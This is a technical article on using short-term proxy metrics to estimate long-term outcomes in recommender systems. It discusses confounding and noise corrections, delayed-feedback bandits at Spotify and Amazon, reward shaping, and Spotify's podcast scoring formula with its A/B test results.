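If early sessions are the only proxy, the index inflates every feature's benefit by a factor of four, so the ranking of features stays the same. The inflation can lead to bad decisions when the team weighs a feature's benefit against its downsides, or compares features that move different proxies. Suppose a rival feature adds 0.3 finished episodes per person. Each finished episode causes 0.3 active days, and the estimate from the logs is 0.35 because free time distorts this signal less. The index predicts a gain of about 0.11 days for the rival and 0.20 for the first feature, so the team picks the first. But the rival's real gain is 0.09 days, nearly twice the first feature's 0.05.

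Confounding can make the predictor exaggerate a change's effect or even get its direction wrong. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* notes that a change might raise engagement but lower retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop where industry experts expected confounding in any index fitted to logs, and some from media platforms doubted that anyone could ever remove it. Two of the organisations at the workshop nevertheless found that effects on such an index correlated highly with effects on the long-term outcome. Published checks gave encouraging results at Netflix, but some of the estimates at Pandora had the wrong sign. An index with biased coefficients can still be useful for deciding what to launch, but it is a poor guide to the size of the benefit.

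### Past experiments as data points

The other method treats each past experiment as one data point, plotting its effect on early sessions against its effect on active days six months later. If one change added 0.2 sessions and 0.02 days, another added 0.5 sessions and 0.05 days, and a third reduced them by 0.3 and 0.03, the slope is 0.1 active days per early session. Differences in users' free time don't inflate this slope, because random assignment gives both arms of an experiment the same share of busy people on average.

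The model behind the regression is

long-run effect = β × (short-run effect) + direct effect,

where the direct effect is whatever reaches the outcome without passing through the proxy. Economists call the random assignment an instrument, meaning a source of change in the proxy that has nothing to do with the users' own circumstances. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that the slope can still be right when direct effects exist, as long as they are unrelated to the effects on the proxy. If the redesigns that add the most sessions also tire people the most, the slope is wrong. Even when it is right, a forecast based on it covers only the part of the benefit that passes through the proxy.

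The obvious regression, of the differences in month-six active days on the differences in early sessions, brings the confounding back. The arms of an experiment have equal shares of busy people only on average. In one experiment, chance may put a few more people with free time in the group with the new feature. That group will then have more early sessions and more active days in month six, even if the feature does nothing. In another experiment the reverse happens, and both numbers fall. Over hundreds of experiments, these chance differences alone produce a line with the same slope as the one fitted to the logs.

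A company can see this by creating placebo experiments, in which it takes the users of its past experiments and randomly reshuffles who counts as having received the new version. Every true effect is now zero, but Sigerson and colleagues report that a plot of the placebo experiments will still show strong relationships between metrics, all due to noise that the two measurements share.

For the podcast app, the regression gives a weighted average of the two slopes:

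measured slope = (share of true effects) × 0.1 + (share of noise) × 0.4.

The shares refer to the variance of the measured short-run effects. If true effects and noise contribute equally, the slope is 0.25. In a placebo experiment, all of the variance is noise, and the slope is 0.4. Adding a thousand more experiments of the same size doesn't lower the slope, because the share of noise stays the same. Putting four times as many users in each experiment cuts the noise variance to a quarter, which lowers the slope from 0.25 to 0.16.

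Bibaut and colleagues measured the size of this problem at Netflix. They estimated effects on one short-term and one long-term metric in 96 comparisons between a new version and a control. With one million users per experiment, which is still more than all but a few companies could enroll, the slope relating the two effects was about 50% steeper than with 15 million.

The noise can also make a harmful proxy look like a good one. People who click more also tend to buy more, so a group that happens to get more of these people will tend to have both more clicks and more purchases. But a change that makes items more like clickbait may raise clicks and lower purchases. In a set of small experiments, the shared noise could hide this negative relationship.

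### Removing the shared noise

One remedy is experiment splitting, which randomly divides each experiment's users into halves A and B, each with its own treated and control users. The team measures the short-run effect in A and the long-run effect in B. A chance surplus of people with free time in A is unrelated to any surplus in B, so the noise in the two measurements is no longer correlated.

Some care is needed with what comes next, because the short-run effects still contain noise, and noise in the predictor flattens a regression line. Each half has half the users and therefore twice the noise variance. In the podcast example, true effects now make up only a third of the variation, and the slope falls to 0.033. That is the right number for forecasting from an equally noisy short-run measurement, but it isn't the causal effect of a session. To get the causal effect, the team divides by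 the covariance between the short-run effects in the two halves:

β = Cov(short-run effect in A, long-run effect in B) / Cov(short-run effect in A, short-run effect in B).

Independent noise drops out of both the top and the bottom, and the result is 0.1.

The other remedies come from research on weak instruments, which barely affect the variable they are meant to change. Most product changes are weak in this sense. Bibaut and colleagues adapt three methods from that research.

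The jackknife is the most extreme form of splitting. It pairs each user's result with the effect estimated from everyone else in the same experiment, so no user's random variation affects both numbers. The method allows the noise to differ between experiments, but it has to process every user's data, which can require too much computation on a large platform.

A cheaper method subtracts the noise. If each experiment has n users, divided equally between two arms, then on average

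covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + (4/n) × covariance between users' metrics.

The company can estimate the last term very accurately from its whole user base, provided the noise is about the same in every experiment. In the podcast example, suppose the true short-run effects have a variance of 1. The noise adds 1, so the measured variance is 2. The noise also adds 0.4 to the true covariance of 0.1 with the long-run effects, so the measured covariance is 0.5 and the slope is a misleading 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. Subtracting the noise from both the covariance and the variance gives a slope of 0.1 / 1 = 0.1.

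The third method, a version of limited information maximum likelihood, rescales the metrics so that the noise is equal in every direction, then fits a line that allows for errors in both coordinates. It is more precise than subtraction when treatments affect the long-term outcome only through the proxies. In simulations where treatments also affected the outcome directly, it was badly biased, while subtraction still recovered the right slope. A team rarely knows that its proxies capture the whole effect, so subtraction seems the safer default.

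Netflix uses the subtraction method to develop its proxies. In a check on smaller samples from its experiments, subtraction removed about 63% of the median bias in the covariance between the short-term and long-term metrics. The benchmark was the same method applied to the full experiments, so the check shows that subtraction reduces bias in small samples, but not whether the proxies miss part of the effect.

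Other, simpler fixes include running larger experiments, dropping the noisiest proxies, and fitting the line only to the experiments with the strongest effects. But Sigerson and colleagues point out that large experiments use up traffic needed for other tests, that dropping a noisy proxy may discard an important part of the effect, and that the strongest experiments are outliers that may not resemble ordinary changes.

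### Experiment size decides which proxy is best

*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) models the noise that proxies share with the long-term outcome. It assumes that the true effects of all experiments come from one distribution and that each experiment adds noise of a known size. Fitting this model to past A/B tests separates the true effects from the noise. In the paper's data from a Google recommender, the noise in many proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term outcome, so uncorrected data would have made those proxies look better than they were.

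They then measure a proxy's quality by how well its measured effect tracks the true effect on the long-term outcome:

quality = r / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects),

where r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. The noise shrinks as an experiment grows, so the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Take two proxies in a test with a million users. Finished episodes have r = 0.9, but the noise variance is eight times that of the true effects, and the quality is 0.9 / 3 = 0.30. Pressing play has r = 0.5 and a noise ratio of only 0.56, which gives 0.40. With 16 million users the qualities become 0.73 and 0.49, and finished episodes win easily.

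Tripuraneni and colleagues combined three proxies in this way, with weights that changed with the size of each test, and evaluated the result on 307 past tests. On tests it had not been fitted to, the combination reached a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an older method with fixed weights and 0.258 for the best single proxy. These are all low. If true effects average about zero and follow a normal distribution, a quality of 0.302 means that the proxy and the long-term outcome have the same sign in only about 60% of tests. In many of the other tests the true effect is close to zero, so the wrong sign does little harm, but even a well-built proxy is often wrong about the direction of the long-term effect.

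In many tests the company does observe the metric it cares about, only with too much noise to use. A subscription service, for example, knows at the end of a test who has cancelled, but most changes affect cancellations too little to detect. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes to decide such tests on a weighted average:

blended effect = a × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on the main metric).

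The best weights are proportional to

[C + (1 + z²) × 2N / n]⁻¹ g.

Here C is the covariance of the true effects across past experiments, N is the covariance of the metrics across users, and n is the number of users in each arm. The launch threshold z is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and g lists how each metric's true effects vary with the main metric's. As n grows, the noise term vanishes and all the weight moves to the main metric. In a small experiment, the noise term dominates and shifts weight to the proxy.

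In Chou's simulations, a team relying on the proxy alone would also launch a feature with no effect on the main metric far more often than the nominal 5% of the time. Larger experiments made this worse, because such a feature usually has some effect on the proxy and a larger experiment is more likely to detect it. With unlimited users, the team would launch half of these features.

Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix tests covering 50 new versions, with clicks as the proxy and plays as the main metric. Clicks were about six times as sensitive as plays, and about 60% of the versions had a statistically significant effect on clicks, compared with 25% for plays. Chou split each experiment in two to check that shared noise wasn't producing the relationship between clicks and plays, and found nearly the same slope.

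| Users per arm | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million (typical) | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million | about 10% | about 90% |

The blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone at all test sizes in the data except the smallest, where it consists entirely of clicks. These returns come from the fitted model. Plays are also a fairly early signal, so the exercise doesn't show how well they reflect members' satisfaction months later.

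### Choosing a route

Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement that companies should learn surrogates from experiments whenever they can. Few companies have run enough long experiments to do this. They need at least as many as there are proxies in the index, and in practice many more, because most effects are small.

The long experiments that exist are an unrepresentative sample of the changes teams test. Teams usually stop a test early when the result is very good or very bad, and reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. Obviously harmful changes are especially rare among them, so the company has to assume that its proxies work as well for losses as for gains. Teams also make further changes during some long experiments, which makes it hard to tell which change caused the result.

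A company also can't simply pool all its data, because a slope learned from changes to notifications may be badly wrong for changes to ranking. The slope can go out of date even for notifications. One workshop participant gave the example of a team whose past experiments show that activity on day 7 goes with activity on day 60. If the team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 rises and the old relationship no longer holds.

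In a 2026 Meta case study (cited by Sigerson and colleagues), Day, Dalton and colleagues use a limited number of past experiments as instruments to build a regularised model that predicts long-term changes in new experiments. Regularisation keeps the weights close to zero unless the data strongly support larger ones. This biases the weights somewhat, but it keeps a model with many proxies from fitting noise in a few experiments.

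Logs work well for new products with no history of experiments, and for rare outcomes such as travel bookings, where the team needs several signs of intent. They also work well for training a recommender, which needs a separate prediction for each pair of user and item. Logs can supply millions of examples for this, while past experiments may supply a few dozen data points, enough to fit a handful of weights. Experiments are the better source when a team makes many changes of the same kind and wants to know how much weight to give a familiar signal.

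Even a few long experiments are enough to check an index fitted to logs, and sometimes to correct it. If the podcast team estimates the value of an early session at 0.1 active days from its experiments and 0.4 from its logs, it can keep the detailed predictor and divide the credit for early sessions by four. That corrects the average, though the right factor may differ between a student with free evenings and a parent who listens on the train.

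## Acting before the outcomes arrive

The podcast team can fit its predictor to old shows, but it also has to decide whether to recommend a show that came out on Monday. It can wait 60 days for the first complete outcomes, or it can train on a fixed short proxy, such as whether listeners return the day after they discover the show. It can also forecast the 60-day outcome from the start and revise the forecast daily.

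### What waiting costs

Suppose the team waits for outcomes to be complete and retrains its model on them every night. On 1 March, the newest recommendations in the training data date from 31 December, so the model reflects how people on their Christmas holidays chose among last year's shows. Yi, Zumwalt and colleagues at Amazon call this problem data staleness in *Progressive Horizon Learning* (2023). They point out that continuous retraining doesn't fix it, because a new example can't enter the training data until its outcome is known.

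Adding users doesn't solve the delay problem either, because until results arrive, extra traffic only means that the system makes more recommendations without feedback. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, simulated a system that chooses among five options and sees each result after 0, 7 or 14 days. The system learned nothing for exactly as long as the delay, and with a 14-day delay it still hadn't settled on a good policy after 60 days.

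### Predicting through an intermediate outcome

An early answer came from DeepMind. Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, take the example of a shop that wants to recommend ebooks people will finish within 90 days. They split the forecast in two, with a day's reading progress in the middle:

P(finish | book) = Σ P(finish | progress) × P(progress | book),

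where the sum runs over the possible levels of progress. Suppose 40% of a new book's buyers have read a third of it after one day. Among buyers of older books, 70% of those who got that far went on to finish, compared with 10% of the rest. The forecast for the new book is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34. The shop can update the 40% every day, while the slow part of the forecast, the 70% and the 10%, comes from all the older books together.

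The gain is largest when many requests for a new item arrive before any outcome does. In that worst case, the excess error of a forecaster that ignores progress grows with the delay multiplied by the number of items. With the split, the excess error grows with the delay plus the number of items.

The split relies on the surrogacy condition, with reading progress as the surrogate. This condition easily fails, because a third of a novella is much less reading than a third of a 900-page history. Mann and colleagues therefore added a correction for each item, learned from the late outcomes as they arrive.

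The researchers tested the idea on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, by predicting whether a project would receive at least three code changes in three weeks. They used the number of changes in the first week as the proxy. When the test switched abruptly from quiet projects to busy ones, both split forecasters, plain and corrected, recovered about two and a half weeks sooner than the direct one. In a second test, on items from an online marketplace, splitting the forecast also helped when new items appeared daily. When the set of items was stable, the plain split forecaster did worse than the direct one, and the corrected one did about as well as the direct one.

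### How the impatient bandit forecasts

Mann and colleagues used one intermediate outcome. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang and colleagues use all 60 days. They record each listener's history with a show as a row of 60 numbers, with a 1 for each day the person listened and a 0 for each day they didn't. The average of these rows over everyone who might discover the show is the show's average trace, θ, and the sum of θ's entries is the expected number of active days.

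Nobody knows θ for a new show, so the model starts from what earlier shows were like:

θ ~ N(μ, Σ), and one listener's row = θ + noise, with noise ~ N(0, V).

Here N is the normal distribution and μ is the average trace of past shows. The matrix Σ describes how activity on different days varies together across shows, for example whether shows with an unusually busy day 7 also tend to have a busy day 40. V describes the same thing across listeners to one show. The forecast depends on averages over many listeners, which are nearly normally distributed even though the individual ones and zeros are not.

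Each morning, one more day of every listener's row becomes known. A Bayesian filter, which revises a probability distribution as evidence comes in, compares the new entries with the model's predictions and adjusts the estimate of the whole trace, including days that haven't happened yet.

The arithmetic is easiest to see with one number in place of 60. Suppose past shows suggest that a new one will bring listeners back on 10 days on average, with a variance of 16. The first week's listening points to 16 return days, and this signal has an error variance of 16. The filter weights the two by their precision:

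new mean = 10 + 16 / (16 + 16) × (16 − 10) = 13

new variance = 16 × 16 / (16 + 16) = 8.

The forecast moves halfway because the signal is exactly as uncertain as the prior, the belief the team held beforehand.

Suppose that 12 of the signal's error variance of 16 comes from having few listeners so far, and 4 from not knowing how a first week translates into two months. Four times as many listeners would cut the 12 to 3, which gives a mean of about 14.2 and a variance of about 4.9. Even unlimited listeners would leave a variance of 3.2, which only more days of data could reduce.

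At Spotify, those days become informative quite early. In the first version of *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) fitted the model to 200 shows from late 2021 and tested it on 200 others from early 2022, using 8.77 million listener records in all. A quarter of the shows brought listeners back on an average of fewer than 2.6 days, and another quarter on more than 4.6. A show's category is little help in predicting this, since shows vary more within categories than between them. But according to the fitted model, with enough listeners the first eight days account for half of the variance between shows, and the first month for 95%.

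### Choosing under uncertainty

A system that always recommends the show with the highest forecast may never correct a forecast that is too low for another show. To avoid this, the impatient bandit uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. For each recommendation, it draws a plausible value for every show from that show's current forecast and picks the show with the highest value.

Suppose the only alternative to the new show is an old favourite that reliably brings people back on 14 days. Before any evidence, the new show's draw beats 14 about 16% of the time, so the show gets that share of the recommendations. After the good first week, its forecast is 13 with a variance of 8, and its share rises to 36%. If the first week had pointed to 4 days instead, the forecast would have dropped to 7 and the share to less than 1%. The randomness is useful when a platform serves thousands of people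 between updates, because a fixed rule would send all of them the same show.

These shares depend heavily on the prior. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) warns about a common default prior that treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for a new item. With this prior, a new item's draw exceeds an established item's 5% success rate 95% of the time. When updates come in batches, nearly everyone sees the new item, however weak, until the next update.

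Zhang and colleagues tested how much their prior contributed by replacing it with an uninformative one that treats each day's outcome as unrelated to the others. The bandit then did about as badly as one that waited 60 days, even though it received every day's data. So the speed comes from what the model learned from earlier shows about how to interpret a first week of data, and a platform without such a history can't expect the same results.

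### Measuring what early evidence is worth

Some outcomes reveal themselves early and others hardly at all. The value of progressive feedback measures how much the incomplete records add to what the completed ones already reveal about a show's average outcome. For normal distributions it is

VoPF = ½ ln(variance given completed records only / variance given all records).

If the first-week signal in the example is everything the early records could reveal, the value is ½ ln(16 / 8) ≈ 0.35.

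Zhang and colleagues use this quantity to limit the bandit's regret, which is the average shortfall compared with always recommending the best show. Apart from a small rounding term,

regret on day t ≤ e^(−VoPF) × (the limit for a bandit that waits).

With a value of 0.35, the limit falls to 71% of what it would be with waiting. If early records explain 95% of the variance, as a month of data does at Spotify, it falls to 22%. If they explain none of it, the limit doesn't fall and the impatient bandit has no advantage. The proof assumes normally distributed outcomes and a correct prior. In simulations that met both conditions, the actual improvement closely followed the measure.

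The calculation counts what early records would contain if the system had recommended the show to every past user. It therefore describes the signals rather than the algorithm, and a company can estimate it from old data to compare signals before building anything.

### Results at Spotify

Zhang and colleagues replayed real listener records for 200 shows and compared four versions of the bandit. One updated daily, one waited for complete outcomes, and one learned only from whether listeners came back on day two. The fourth received all 60 days of data immediately, which is impossible in practice but shows the best achievable result.

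The daily version came close to the impossible one. The waiting version learned nothing for 60 days and then improved. When McDonald and colleagues first ran this comparison, the day-two version matched the daily one for about a month and then stopped improving. It had settled on a small group of shows that were good at bringing people back the next day but not over two months. In the later run, the day-two version did about as badly as the waiting version for the first 60 days and kept falling further behind afterwards.

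Waiting looks even worse when the catalogue keeps changing. In another simulation, the list always held 60 shows, and each day a new show replaced the oldest. By the time a show's first complete outcomes arrived, it was about to leave, so the waiting bandit had almost no chance to use them. It did no better than the day-two version, and the daily version had less than half the total regret of either.

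Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users on a home-screen shelf of podcasts new to the listener. Both groups got rankings based partly on Spotify's stickiness models, which predict return days. In the control group, those models learned only from completed 60-day records and gave every recent show the same default estimate. In the treatment group, the models used the filter.

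| Change per recommendation seen | Recently released shows | All shows on the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| First listens | nearly +30% | slightly lower |
| Active days over 60 days | over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes over 60 days | over +50% | over +10% |

These effects are very large for a mature product. Six months later, Zhang and colleagues found that the filter had moved recommendations away from the half of recent shows with the lowest listener retention and toward those with the highest. The number of recommendations for recent shows rose by only about 2%, so the effects don't come from showing more new podcasts.

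The test is strong evidence that using early records works better than waiting for the full outcomes. It is weaker evidence about exploration, because the live system ranked shows by their average forecasts and did not use Thompson sampling. Its models also learn from people who discover a show elsewhere in the app, for instance through search, so new shows may collect some listeners without deliberate exploration. The figures count only listening that began with a click on the shelf. Some of that listening may have replaced time spent on other podcasts, and the published results don't include a change in total listening.

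### Amazon's lengthening horizon

Spotify had hundreds of comparable shows to learn from, but a company launching a new kind of recommendation may have nothing comparable. Amazon's progressive horizon learning suits such a company better. Yi and colleagues train one neural network to predict the same outcome at several horizons, such as whether a customer is still subscribed after 1, 7, 14, 30 and 60 days. Each prediction feeds into the prediction for the next horizon.

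For each customer, the training loss is

Σ λ(t) × m(t) × error(t),

summed over the horizons t. The weight λ(t) sets how much each horizon matters. The mask m(t) is 0 until the outcome at that horizon is known, and then becomes 1. A customer who joined ten days ago therefore already contributes to the 1-day and 7-day predictions, and the shared layers of the network keep receiving fresh data.

The system bases its recommendations on the prediction with the longest horizon that has enough completed outcomes, for instance 10,000, and passes an accuracy test. Ten days after launch, that can be at most the 7-day prediction. Two months later, it may be the 60-day one. The method therefore starts with a short-term proxy and switches to longer-term predictions once they qualify, whereas the Spotify filter targets the full 60 days from the start.

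Yi and colleagues simulated 5,000 customers a day and ten items, with 30-day survival as the goal. Their system needed two days of random recommendations to get started, while systems that trained only on the 30-day outcome needed 31. By about day 15, before any 30-day outcomes had arrived, their system was outperforming all the others, and its lead was larger when customer behaviour drifted. Systems that trained on one-day survival started just as fast but eventually did worse than those that trained on the 30-day outcome.

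In a live test, the method raised 30-day retention by 0.68% (±0.12%) over Amazon's existing rules, compared with 0.21% (±0.12%) for a bandit trained on a short-term proxy. The method also used a much larger network and differed from the bandit in other ways, so the extra gain can't all be attributed to the longer horizon. In a second test, the method raised 28-day engagement by 4.1%. Random recommendations raised it by 2.5%, which suggests that the existing rules were easy to beat.

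### When early evidence misleads

People come to like some shows gradually. Suppose a language course's listeners return on 16 days on average, mostly in the second month. Its first-week data suggest only 4 days, so the forecast drops to 7 with a variance of 8, and the course gets less than 1% of recommendations when it competes with the old favourite. The actual average is more than three standard deviations above the forecast, so the forecast is much too low and its variance is much too small.

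The daily bandit can recover from this mistake. People who have already started the course keep listening, and the model receives data from their later days without any new recommendations. If the first group was large enough, the forecast rises in the second month. A bandit trained on day two doesn't use that later data, so it can't correct the mistake this way.

A better prior would avoid part of the mistake. The Spotify model allows a separate prior for each category, so if language courses generally start slowly, their prior can reflect that. The model works less well for a rare slow starter in a category of fast ones, because a single normal distribution represents every show as a variation on one typical pattern.

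The first listeners may also be unusual. The model assumes that people who get the same recommendation at different times respond alike. But a famous host's new show may attract devoted fans first, and their listening would make the forecast too high for everyone else.

In the worst case, the early signal ranks the options backwards. Lee and colleagues work at Thumbtack, an online marketplace that sends users push notifications and wants them to convert, meaning make a purchase or booking, within 30 days. The company had trained its system on a same-day signal, which looked like a good proxy because users who gave it were more likely to convert. But when the team compared the five messages, the ones that did best on the signal tended to do worst on conversions, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. Measuring the signal over a longer window made the correlation positive.

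Five messages are too few to establish a correlation, and Lee and colleagues call the evidence directional. A later test at the same company gave similar evidence, since a one-day reward would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days. Lee and colleagues recommend a simple check before launch. A team averages the early signal and the late outcome separately for each option, ranks the options by each average, and drops the early signal if the two rankings clearly disagree. The check needs some completed outcomes from a period when the company chose messages at random, so a team still has to wait for late outcomes once.

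Some outcomes never arrive unless someone pays to measure them, as with a health assessment after advice from an app. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, use the early signal to decide which people to assess. An assessment is worth most where the candidate policies would have acted differently and the early signal leaves the result in doubt. For each person, the system learns from

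forecast + (outcome − forecast) / (probability of measuring)

if it measured the outcome, and from the forecast alone if it didn't. Suppose the forecast is 0.6, the true outcome is 1 and the system measures one such case in four. It learns from 0.6 + 0.4 / 0.25 = 2.2 in a quarter of cases and from 0.6 in the rest, which averages exactly 1. A poor forecast therefore adds noise but doesn't pull the policy toward the wrong goal. The method assumes that the outcome is available as soon as someone pays for it, so it reduces the cost of measurement but not the delay.

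## Building long-term value into a recommender

A team that can forecast a long-term outcome can either keep its existing training goal and use the forecast as a hint to speed up learning, or make the forecast the goal. The choice matters most when the forecast is wrong, because a wrong forecast produces a bad recommender if it is the goal but only wastes time if it is a hint.

### Shaping keeps the best policy

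Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. The designer gives each state a number called its potential, Φ. For the podcast app, Φ could be today's forecast of how many more days the listener will play a show. At every step, the system receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

This method is potential-based shaping. The system gets a bonus as soon as the forecast rises and pays it back when the forecast falls.

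Suppose there is no discounting and a listener's forecast starts at 3 days. It rises to 5 when they finish an episode, drops to 1 during a busy week, and reaches 0 when the 60 days are over. The added rewards are +2, −4 and −1, which sum to −3. Any other route from 3 to 0 gives the same sum, because everything in between cancels. In general, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows in a few lines, shaping changes the return of a sequence of T steps by

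γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

The policy doesn't affect the first state, and the other term is zero if the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a sequence ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this as a condition of the guarantee. Shaping then shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the best policy stays best however poor the forecast is.

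Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other added reward can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts how a simulated cyclist, rewarded for progress toward its destination, learned to ride in circles. A podcast app's recommender could learn a similar loop if the app rewarded rises in the forecast and ignored falls. It could hide a show until the forecast dropped from 8 days to 3, bring the show back to raise the forecast to 8, collect 5 points and start again. With potential-based shaping, the recommender loses 5 points when the forecast drops, so the full cycle earns nothing.

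Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a shaped learner makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial Q-values come from the potential. A forecast used as the potential is therefore a first guess that experience later corrects. The proof assumes the potential stays fixed, but companies frequently retrain their forecasts. Later work extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time, but Bahrpeyma finds little theory on how a changing potential interacts with neural networks and stored data.

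The same guarantee makes shaping useless for many recommenders. If the ordinary reward is 1 for each play, the best policy is still the one that gets the most plays, even if the potential is a perfect forecast of listening over two months. Shaping helps only if the ordinary reward is the long-term outcome, and even then the team has to wait for that outcome. In a contextual bandit, shaping doesn't help at all, because each recommendation is a complete sequence. The next potential is therefore zero, and the bonus is −Φ(current state), which is the same for every show the app could suggest.

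### Replacing the reward or spreading it out

A team whose current reward is short-term therefore has to change the goal. It can train on a replacement reward, such as Google's surrogate rewards for topic variety and home page visits. A replacement reward deliberately changes which policy is best, but any error in the surrogate becomes an error in the goal. Bahrpeyma notes that the guarantees for reward shaping don't carry over to replacement rewards.

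*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) offers one answer to the credit problem. It keeps the final outcome as the goal but moves the reward to earlier steps. A network is trained to predict the total return of a whole sequence, and each step's reward is the change in that prediction. Suppose the network predicts 4 listening days when a listener first sees a show, 6 after they finish an episode, and 11 after the app suggests the show again in week three. The actual total is 12. Instead of receiving all 12 at the end, the learner receives 4 for the first view, 2 for the finished episode, 5 for the repeat suggestion, and the remaining 1 at the end.

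The rewards for each listener still sum to 12, so the same policies remain best. Learning is easier because less of an action's effect lies in the future. In the ideal case none of it does, and the learner can estimate an action's value by averaging the rewards that immediately follow it. Ordinary temporal-difference learning has to pass a late reward back step by step, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed to correct its errors can grow exponentially with the delay. RUDDER learned much faster on artificial tasks with delayed rewards and improved scores on Atari games, especially those with late rewards.

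RUDDER guarantees that the best policy stays the same only if the redistributed rewards sum to the true return, at least on average. If a company redistributes predicted returns and never corrects them against the actual ones, the best policy can change. The network also learns only from completed sequences, so RUDDER helps assign credit but doesn't help with a show released last week.

### How Spotify scores a podcast

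At Spotify, Maystre and colleagues changed the goal by ranking podcasts on their estimated Q-value. They assumed that recommendations help people mainly by starting a listening habit with a particular show, so their system predicts only what a listener will do with that show, not what else they will do in the app.

The system keeps three kinds of information about each listener. A list of numbers called a vector describes their general taste in audio, and a set of context features covers things like the time of day. The new element was the content-relationship state, a summary of the person's history with one show. It consists of several moving averages that update daily:

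Z(tomorrow) = αZ(today) + (1 − α) × (1 if the person listened today, otherwise 0).

The smaller α is, the faster an average discounts old behavior. With α = 0.5 and α = 0.9, someone who tried a show once and then ignored it for three days has averages of about 0.06 and 0.07. A long-time daily listener who has just missed three days has averages of about 0.13 and 0.73. The two people's averages are fairly similar at α = 0.5, but the average at α = 0.9 shows that the second person has a habit.

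A stickiness model then predicts the number of days, out of the next 60, on which a listener will return to the show. The prediction is the dot product of the listener's taste vector and the show's stickiness vector, so a show can be sticky for some people and not for others. Spotify fits each show's vector by least squares, using data from listeners who discovered the show more than 60 days earlier. The filter in *Impatient Bandits* later removed this 60-day wait.

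The value of recommending a show is

[P(listens today | recommended) − P(listens today | not recommended)] × [(1 + V₁) − V₀],

plus a term that is the same for every show. V₁ is the expected number of future listening days if the person listens today, and V₀ is the number if they don't. The first bracket is the effect of the recommendation on listening today. The second is the effect of listening today on total listening, where the 1 counts today itself.

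The formula becomes simpler for shows the listener has never tried. Spotify chose shows for a holdback group in the usual way but never displayed them, and people in that group were about ten times less likely to discover the show chosen for them. The chance of listening without a recommendation is therefore close to zero, and so is V₀. What remains is

score = P(listens if recommended) × (1 + expected return days).

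Suppose 10% of people try show A when the app recommends it, and they return on 1 day on average. For show B, 6% try it and they return on 5 days on average. Show A scores 0.10 × (1 + 1) = 0.20 and show B scores 0.06 × (1 + 5) = 0.36. As with the interview show and the history series, the better choice is the show that fewer people try. The choice is fairly robust to forecast errors, because B stays ahead as long as its listeners actually return on more than about 2.3 days.

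The full formula matters for shows that people already know. A daily listener might have a 60% chance of playing a show today if the app recommends it and 55% if it doesn't, with 30 future listening days if they play it and 29 if they don't. The recommendation is worth 0.05 × (1 + 30 − 29) = 0.10. For someone who has drifted away, the chances might be 12% and 2%, and the future days 8 and 3. The recommendation is worth 0.10 × (1 + 8 − 3) = 0.60, although this person is much less likely to press play. In an analysis of past data on three podcasts, Maystre and colleagues also found that recommendations often had the greatest estimated effect on people with lower engagement. They had not confirmed this with an A/B test, partly because such a system has to update everyone's content-relationship states in near real time.

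### What the formula leaves out

This simplicity depends on several assumptions. The reward is one point for each show a person plays on a given day, whether they listen for two minutes or two hours. The model also assumes that every user has a fixed daily chance of leaving Spotify, whatever the app recommends, so the formula gives no credit to a recommendation that persuades someone to keep their subscription.

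Another assumption is that recommending one show has no side effects on other shows. If the app doesn't recommend the history series today, future listening to it can't depend on which show the app recommends instead. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably false. A successful recommendation may replace other listening, a good one may make people more willing to try the next, and an annoying one may make them close the app.

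The model also needs the surrogacy condition, with tomorrow's content-relationship state as the surrogate. This assumption lets Spotify learn stickiness from discoveries anywhere in the app, rather than only the few that began with a particular banner.

Under these assumptions, a team can improve one part of the app without redesigning the rest. The banner team picks the show with the highest Q-value, which estimates a user's total reward if every other recommendation, today and later, continues as before. If the Q-values are correct, this choice can't reduce the user's expected total reward. The search team can do the same with its own model of immediate clicks, while a central team maintains the stickiness models for all teams.

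### Two A/B tests

Spotify first tested the formula on the home-screen banner in 12 markets. Each user received one recommendation during the test week, chosen from 3 to 74 shows, and Spotify tracked their listening for 60 days. The control group received the show with the highest predicted chance of an immediate listen. For 37% of users, all the policies chose the same show, so the results cover the other 63%.

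People in the treatment group were less likely to try the recommended show, but over 60 days they averaged 81% more minutes and 32% more active days listening to it. Median minutes were also more than 80% higher, so the increase didn't come only from a few enthusiasts.

The banner test also checked the surrogacy assumption. The stickiness model was trained on data from people who found shows anywhere in the app, including through search, yet its forecasts for people who found them on the banner were almost perfectly calibrated. For this kind of recommendation, how people find a show seems to make little difference. The test didn't show whether the extra minutes had replaced other listening.

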